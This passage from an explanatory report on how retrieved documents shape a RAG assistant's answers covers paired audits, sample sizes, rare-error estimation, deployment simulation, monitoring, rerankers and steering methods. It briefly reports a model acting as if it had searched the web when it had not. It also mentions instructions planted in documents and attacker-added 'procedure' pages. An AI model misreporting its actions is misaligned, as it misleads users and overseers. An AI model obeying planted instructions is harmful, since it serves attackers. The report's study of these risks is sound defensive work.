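The average over an answer's tokens also discards their order, so it can't show whether the assistant checked the delivery date before or after it reached a decision. The answers had at most 4,096 tokens, far fewer than a typical reasoning trace on an olympiad problem. The metamodel also needs the hidden states of a model that has already processed the document, so it could save developers from generating many answers, but it can't assess a help page that nobody has written yet. To test the forecasts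 directly, researchers could forecast the states for pairs of prompts that differ in one document and compare the forecast differences with the real ones.

A model's behaviour may not be fully determined when it finishes reading the prompt. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ran four reasoning models ten times on each prompt in tests of six behaviours, such as refusing a request or obeying an instruction planted in a document. Depending on the model and the behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some runs but not in others. For those prompts, developers can only predict a probability before the model generates its first token.

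Forecasts made during the reasoning trace can use what the model has written so far. A classifier applied to the model's hidden state after each sentence predicted the more likely behaviour with 64% to 91% accuracy. In one example, the model complied in seven of ten continuations when its trace began with "Okay" and in four of ten when it began with "Alright". Kortukov and colleagues cite this as a sign that small differences in wording matter, but with so few samples, chance could explain the gap.

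*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) estimated the number of tokens remaining in an answer from the hidden states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The estimates were better during the answer than at the end of the prompt, and they rose by more than 70 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait". Unrelated text makes some models write "Wait" less often, so part of its effect on trace length may be predictable only after the trace has begun.

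### A paired audit

The more dependable method is to run the system and compare. For the shop, a developer could ask every question in four conditions:

- No documents: the prompt contains only the question.
- Relevant: the prompt adds the documents that answer it, such as the 30-day policy and the exceptions procedure.
- Distractors: the prompt adds the relevant documents and some distracting ones, such as the returns policy for another class of goods.
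- Random: the prompt adds the relevant documents and unrelated text with as many tokens as the distractors, in the same position.

The second condition minus the first gives the effect the developer wants from retrieval. The fourth minus the second gives the effect of extra text, and the third minus the fourth gives the effect of that text's resemblance to the question. Another condition with only distractors would show whether the assistant declines to answer when its documents are insufficient.

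For each run, the developer records the decision, the number of reasoning tokens, the number of self-checks and whether the assistant declined. The developer can count self-checks only if the reasoning trace is visible.

The choice of distractors can affect the conclusion. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used the same 500 questions with two kinds of distractor. By one measure of correctness, one instruction beat another when a model had written the distractors, but not when they came from other questions. The shop's developer should therefore use pages that the shop's own search returns by mistake as the distractors.

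*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two controls. A null test compares two sets of runs from the same condition, so any difference between them must be noise. A positive control makes a change with a known effect, such as replacing "30 days" with "45 days" in the policy. If the audit misses that effect, its failure to detect an effect from the parking policy is weak evidence that there is none.

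### How many questions and runs?

Every condition uses the same questions, so the developer can compare results question by question, which removes variation in question difficulty from the comparison. Suppose the assistant gets 400 of 500 questions right with the relevant documents and 388 with distractors added. If the two conditions used different questions, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. With the same questions, the developer can count the answers that changed. If distractors turned 18 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance 2.3% of the time, by the exact McNemar test.

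With several runs per question, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions. At the 5% significance level and 80% power, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest average change the developer wants to detect, and K is the number of runs per question in each condition. The variance of the effect across questions is ω², and the variances across repeated runs of one question are σ₁² and σ₂² in the two conditions.

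Suppose ω² is 0.01 and both run-to-run variances are 0.1. With 200 questions, each run once per condition, the smallest change the audit can detect is about 9 percentage points. Running each question ten times per condition lowers this to 3.4 points and takes 4,000 runs in total. Spreading the same 4,000 runs over 2,000 questions would lower it to 2.9 points, but would require collecting and grading 1,800 more questions.

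The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If twenty questions concern one help page, a flaw in that page affects them all, and the audit provides less information than twenty independent questions would. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage. The developer should treat all questions about one page as a group.

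Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the random variation, because this can change the quantity being measured. In one of his examples, it raises the average score from 67% to 75%. An audit should use the settings that customers will get.

Measuring four outcomes in each of three comparisons gives twelve tests. If the tests were independent and no effect existed, at least one would look significant at the 5% level 46% of the time, so the developer should choose the main outcome in advance. Suppose the largest acceptable change is 3 points. An estimated fall of 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 1.9, would be acceptable because the whole interval is within that limit. An interval from a fall of 8 to a rise of 7 would also be "not significant", but it would not rule out a change of more than 3 points.

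### Effects too rare for the audit

If an error has probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer therefore needs about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an error with a rate of 0.3%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same arithmetic to an audit of 100,000 conversations, which has a 95% chance of catching a failure with a rate of 0.003%.

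Tests before deployment can miss rare errors. If 300 runs produce no error, the developer can rule out only error rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. A shop that gets 20,000 questions a month could still have up to about 200 errors a month. Showing that a document caused a rare error takes far more data than seeing the error. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, a developer needs roughly 8,000 runs with the document and 8,000 without it.

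These runs must cover many questions because the risk can be concentrated in a few of them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful questions in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. The model's single most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but 74.0% of them produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples. Even harmless rewording could change a question's risk by several orders of magnitude.

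Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model gives harmful replies by altering its hidden states to make such replies common. They then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A developer could try the same method on an error caused by retrieved documents, but would need access to the model's internals and a way to make that error more common.

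In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful reply, then used the ten riskiest to estimate the risk from the worst question in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution, which a developer can't guarantee.

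### Why real use escapes a fixed test set

A collection of 500 chunks allows about 255 billion different sets of five, ignoring order. A search will never return most of them, but nobody can list in advance which ones it will return. Staff also edit pages after the audit, and customers ask about products that didn't exist when the developer wrote the questions.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. For disallowed content, when the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no better overall than assuming that every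 rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

The simulation's largest error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, changes in what users asked would have made the predictions wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

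A shop's developer could use the same method to test a proposed help page by saving last month's questions with the text the search returned, adding the page to a copy of the collection, and running the questions again. Williams and colleagues changed the model rather than the documents and excluded conversations with attached files, so their accuracy figures don't apply to this test. But their largest errors suggest copying the whole search system, including its settings, as well as the questions.

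Simulations are less accurate with old conversations than with recent ones. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the simulation with public chats from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were within about a factor of three of the actual rates on average, but the errors for six types of misbehaviour linked to tools and multi-step work were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

### Monitoring after release

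Monitoring covers the documents and questions that occur in deployment, but its methods are still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, found that practitioners lack trusted standards and are often unsure what to measure. For RAG, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) recommends assessing the search and the generated answers separately.

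When a measure such as the refusal rate moves, the developer has to find out why. *Re:CAP* (2026), which describes a system for auditing searches, suggests keeping the model versions fixed and measuring how much results vary between identical runs. A larger change then points to the search side, such as a refreshed index or a new embedding model. On live traffic, it could also mean that customers have started asking different questions. Running a fixed set of questions every day, once with saved documents and once with live search, would help separate these causes:

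| What changed | Fixed questions, saved documents | Fixed questions, live search | Customers' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | changes | changes | changes |
| The pages or the search | stays the same | changes | changes |
| What customers ask | stays the same | stays the same | changes |

Reviewing a small sample of answers can be a slow way to detect a rise in errors. Suppose staff review 200 answers a week and normally find four errors. An alarm set to go off at eight or more errors would do so by chance about one week in 20. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would still fail to go off in almost half of the weeks. Ordinary fluctuation can also be large. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

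Automatic checks can cover every answer. *LatentAudit* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the model's internal states to estimate whether an answer is faithful to its documents. On medical questions, it ranked a faithful answer above an unfaithful one 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, depending on the model. It did worse on answers that the documents only partly supported. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would classify the refusal of the lamp return as faithful when the search had missed the exceptions procedure, because the refusal follows from the 30-day policy.

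Live traffic also doesn't show what the assistant would have done with other documents. For a random sample of questions, the developer could rerun the assistant with one document removed or replaced, without showing the customer the result. This would extend the paired audit to documents and questions that no one anticipated.

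## What can developers do to control the effect?

Developers can effectively change how much a model relies on retrieved text, but most methods change its reliance on true and false documents alike. A model that follows its documents more closely therefore also follows the false ones more closely. To avoid this, a method must distinguish good evidence from bad, which one recent reranker does to some extent.

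### The reliance trade-off

Consider only the cases in which a document and the model's parametric knowledge disagree and one of them is right. Let q be the share of these cases in which the document is right, t the rate at which the model follows right documents, and f the rate at which it follows wrong ones. Then

accuracy = q × t + (1 − q) × (1 − f)

Suppose the documents are right in 90% of conflicts, and the model follows right and wrong ones 80% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. If the developer raises both rates to 95%, accuracy rises to 86%, but the model now rejects only 5% of the wrong documents instead of 20%. In a poor collection, where documents are right in only 40% of conflicts, the same change lowers accuracy from 44% to 41%. Making the model follow fewer wrong documents, without following fewer right ones, would raise accuracy with either collection.

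### Before the prompt: filtering, reranking and compressing

An ordinary reranker, which scores only relevance, may not add much accuracy. In tests by Sun and colleagues on seven sets of questions, reranking raised three small models' average scores by only 1.0 to 1.9 points.

Relevance can even favour misleading pages when the question contains a false premise. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, give the example "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?", which is likely to match pages that promote the supposed cure. They trained a reranker to prefer documents that lead a model to the right answer even when the question is misleading:

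1. Take a question with a known answer, and have a language model write five misleading versions. Some assume something false, as in "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" Others add a sentence on an unrelated topic.
2. Search with the original question and with each misleading version.
3. Have a model answer every misleading version with one document at a time. A document's score is the share of versions that the model answers correctly with it.
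4. Train a small network to predict this score from a question and a document.

The table shows how often Qwen-3-8B answered correctly with the documents that each reranker chose. The questions came from Natural Questions.

| Reranker | Original questions | Misleading versions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.1% | 40.9% | 0.21 seconds |
| Same training data, simpler method | 54.3% | 48.0% | 0.21 seconds |
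| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 51.0% | about 20 seconds |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 53.9% | 52.6% | 0.22 seconds |

The new reranker beat the ordinary one on both the original and the misleading questions, but much of the gain came from its training data. The simpler method, trained on the same data, achieved more than half of the gain on the misleading questions. The new method scored 4.6 points higher than the simpler one on those questions and 0.4 points lower on the original ones.

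The system can also use the scores to decide when to decline to answer. When it declined the 20% of misleading questions with the lowest scores, accuracy on the rest rose from 52.6% to 62.0%. For every 100 questions, that avoids 17 wrong answers and loses 3 right ones. Declining half raised accuracy to 78.0%, avoiding 36 wrong answers but losing 14 right ones.

In this experiment, the researchers put the errors in the questions rather than planting false documents. The lamp question has no false premise, so the results don't show whether the reranker would reject the shop's old returns policy. Reranking also can't recover an exceptions procedure that the search missed.

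Compression shortens the text that remains. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* advises developers to look for the smallest set of useful tokens that makes the desired result likely. For long tasks, it suggests summarising the conversation as it nears the context limit, deleting old tool results, or giving searches to separate agents that each return a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The guide includes no measurements of these methods, and it warns that aggressive summarising can remove details that matter later, which in the shop's case could include the rule about slow deliveries.

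An agent can also keep only file names or links in its prompt and open the documents when it needs them. This is slower, but Anthropic points out that names, folders and timestamps can help a model judge what a file is for. For example, the name "returns-2023" suggests that the file may be out of date, while a chunk of its text may not include the year.

### In the prompt: labels, instructions and authority

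Labelling each document with its source and date takes little effort. Anthropic recommends separating the parts of a prompt with tags or headings, though it expects the exact format to matter less as models improve. A label only helps if the model uses it, and agents with outdated experience mostly ignored a label giving the service's version, so it makes sense to add a rule for using the label, such as "If two policies disagree, follow the one with the later date." Such a rule could lower f without lowering t, but a developer should test it on pairs of old and current pages.

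General instructions about which source to trust can have a very large effect, as they did on GPT-5.5, but they are less selective. Telling a model to use its own knowledge would probably also make it reject many accurate documents that contradict its memory.

AI companies also publish rules on whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes a "chain of command", and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, which helps the model resolve conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. Retrieved text has no authority by default. A commentary by thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes the first version's rule that models must treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as "information rather than instructions". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes a later version that still ranks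 untrusted data last.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. It aims to give Claude enough understanding of a situation to work out suitable rules for itself.

Rules about authority apply to commands, so they don't determine which facts a model should believe. The assistant can treat the shop's old policy page purely as information and still believe its 60-day limit. The exceptions procedure, however, consists of instructions that the developer wants the assistant to follow, so the assistant shouldn't treat it purely as information. The developer can solve this by writing in the system prompt that the assistant should follow the shop's procedures. But if an attacker can add a page to the same collection, a planted "procedure" might gain the same authority.

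### Inside the model: a dial between context and memory

A developer with access to a model's hidden states can change its reliance on context without changing the prompt. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found a single direction in the hidden state that works like a dial. They located it in Llama-3.1-8B in four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that share a false statement ("The capital of France is London") and a question, but differ in one instruction. One tells the model to ignore the context, and the other tells it to use only the context.
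2. Train the model on such pairs until it reliably answers "Paris" to one prompt and "London" to the other.
3. Copy attention outputs from one prompt's run into the other's to find the layers that carry the instruction. Changing layers 12 to 16 at the last token was enough to switch the answer.
4. Choose a direction in the hidden state after layer 16. Swap only the part of the state along that direction between the two runs, and adjust the direction until the swap reverses the answer as often as possible.

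To use the dial, the developer removes the instruction from the prompt and sets the state's value along the direction by hand. Let h be the hidden state, u the direction (a list of numbers with length 1), and u·h the state's current value along it. The new state is

h′ = h + (c − u·h) × u

Minder and colleagues set c to 6 to make the model follow the context and to −6 to make it use its memory. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), then u·h is 3, and setting c to −6 gives h′ = (5, 0) − 9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −7.2). The value along u is now −6, and the component perpendicular to u is unchanged.

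Minder and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model answered correctly in both settings. The trained model got 83% of pairs right with the dial and 95% with written instructions. The same direction also worked in the standard instruction-tuned Llama, which had no training on this task. It got 73% of pairs right with the dial, far more than with written instructions. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

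The dial lets developers control the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to decide whether a document deserves trust, and the researchers leave automatic adjustment to future work. They also found that the dial worked better when the model could copy the answer from the context than when it had to use the context in a calculation. The dial wouldn't resolve the shop's conflict, because both limits are in the context. Turning it towards memory would make the assistant guess what shops usually allow, and turning it towards the context wouldn't help the assistant identify the current policy.

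Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a similar control without training the model. They gave three small models sentences containing a false answer. Some of the sentences were relevant to the question, such as one placing a ridge in the wrong continent, and others mentioned the same wrong continent in an unrelated context. The difference between the average hidden states for the two groups gave them a steering vector:

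v = average state with irrelevant sentences − average state with relevant sentences

Adding a multiple of v to a hidden state makes the model treat a relevant sentence more as if it were irrelevant, and subtracting it does the opposite. Subtracting 3 × v at the question's subject, at the answer word in the context, or at the last token was enough to make a model copy the answer from the context. The researchers could make a model recall a stored fact instead only by adding 30 × v at the false answer word in the context, which made the text less fluent.

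"Copying is easier to induce than recall" refers to the size of the push and the places where it works, not to the success rate. With Gemma2-2B on PopQA, the best setting for recall restored the stored answer in 66% of cases, while the best setting for copying succeeded in 34%. The models tested had only one to two billion parameters, and each document was a single artificial sentence.

Having to intervene at the false word is a serious practical limit, because a developer who already knew which word in a help page was false could correct it.

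Li and colleagues, who found that attention heads can change roles between types of conflict, adjust the heads' outputs instead. Their method, JuICE, uses four examples to find heads that move the model toward the desired source in every type of conflict tested. It then runs the model twice, recording those heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. Recording the outputs first keeps a change to one head from distorting the output recorded from another. The method can strengthen the influence of either the document or the model's memory, so the developer again has to choose between them.

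### Training on imperfect search results

Training can make a model better at using documents, but the effect depends on the training data. When Longpre and colleagues trained a model on passages with swapped answers, it almost stopped relying on memory. That would help when the documents are current but hurt when they are false.

Sun and colleagues tried to make the model reason over its evidence. They trained a selector to find sets of documents that let the model answer correctly about half the time, so that the evidence was sufficient but not easy to use. They then trained the model on those sets with reinforcement learning and discarded the selector. Qwen2.5-7B's average score was 26.9% with ordinary retrieval, 31.8% after conventional training on retrieved documents, and 39.1% after training on the selected sets.

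The selector seems to explain only a small part of this gain. When the researchers didn't train the selector, the average on three of the datasets fell from 44.2% to 42.2%, but the score on HotpotQA rose from 38.8% to 41.9%. Most of the improvement probably came from training on real search results. Those results include distracting and incomplete documents, but the overall scores don't measure how the model treats a convincing false document.

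### Copying exactly in the middle of reasoning

Even a model that relies on the right document can misquote it. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave models a long list of keys and random values and asked for one key's value. Some prompts stated the key, while others gave a mathematics problem whose solution was the key. They also took problems that the models had solved correctly, stopped the trace when the model began looking up the value, and supplied the key and the exact start of its entry. The table gives the share of correct values for prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

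| Model | Key stated | Key from a problem | Start of the entry supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 37.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1% | 32.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% |

Whitecross and Rahimi call this effect "lost in thought". In one case, Qwen3-8B worked out that the key was 2880, listed more than 250 keys, and then invented a value. It gave the same wrong value when the researchers supplied the start of the entry.

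The researchers suspect that related text in the trace distracts the model when it copies. The amount of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Distill-Llama wrote almost 2,000 fewer tokens on average when it had to solve a problem, yet its accuracy fell by nearly half.

RecaLLM lets a model quote from its context whenever it needs to while reasoning. Reciting the evidence beforehand works only if the model already knows what it will need. To begin a quotation, the model writes a special marker, and the software then blocks every token that wouldn't continue an exact match with earlier text. Suppose a shop's pages in the context contain "30 days from delivery" and "30 days from the order". After quoting "30 days from", the model can only continue with "delivery" or "the", or end the quotation.

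The researchers first trained models on about 1,600 traces with such quotations. They then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 tasks, with a reward for correct answers and for quoting the right evidence. Part of the reward was approximately

√(answer score × evidence score)

This part of the reward is close to zero if either score is zero, so a lucky answer without evidence earns less. Although the training prompts had at most about 10,000 tokens, training also helped on prompts of 128,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 23.0% to 97.6% on short prompts where the key came from a problem, and from 7.5% to 86.3% on long ones. Its average on HELMET, a broader test of long prompts, rose from 37.4% to 53.5%. The Llama version improved by a similar amount overall, but its summarising score fell from 39.2% to 31.0%.

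Requiring exact quotation helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A version of RecaLLM trained without the block on inexact tokens scored 72.1% on keys from mathematics problems, compared with 92.8% for the version trained with it. But on ordinary questions about documents, the version without the block scored 69.5% compared with 63.4% when the question needed one fact, and 70.2% compared with 62.2% when it needed several. Those questions are closer to what a shop's assistant receives, so its developer should test both versions.

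The block also guarantees only that the quoted words appear earlier in the prompt or the model's own output, since Whitecross and Rahimi allow quotations from both. The words can therefore come from a false document or from a mistake the model made earlier in its trace. If the assistant quoted the old policy, RecaLLM would reproduce the 60-day limit exactly.
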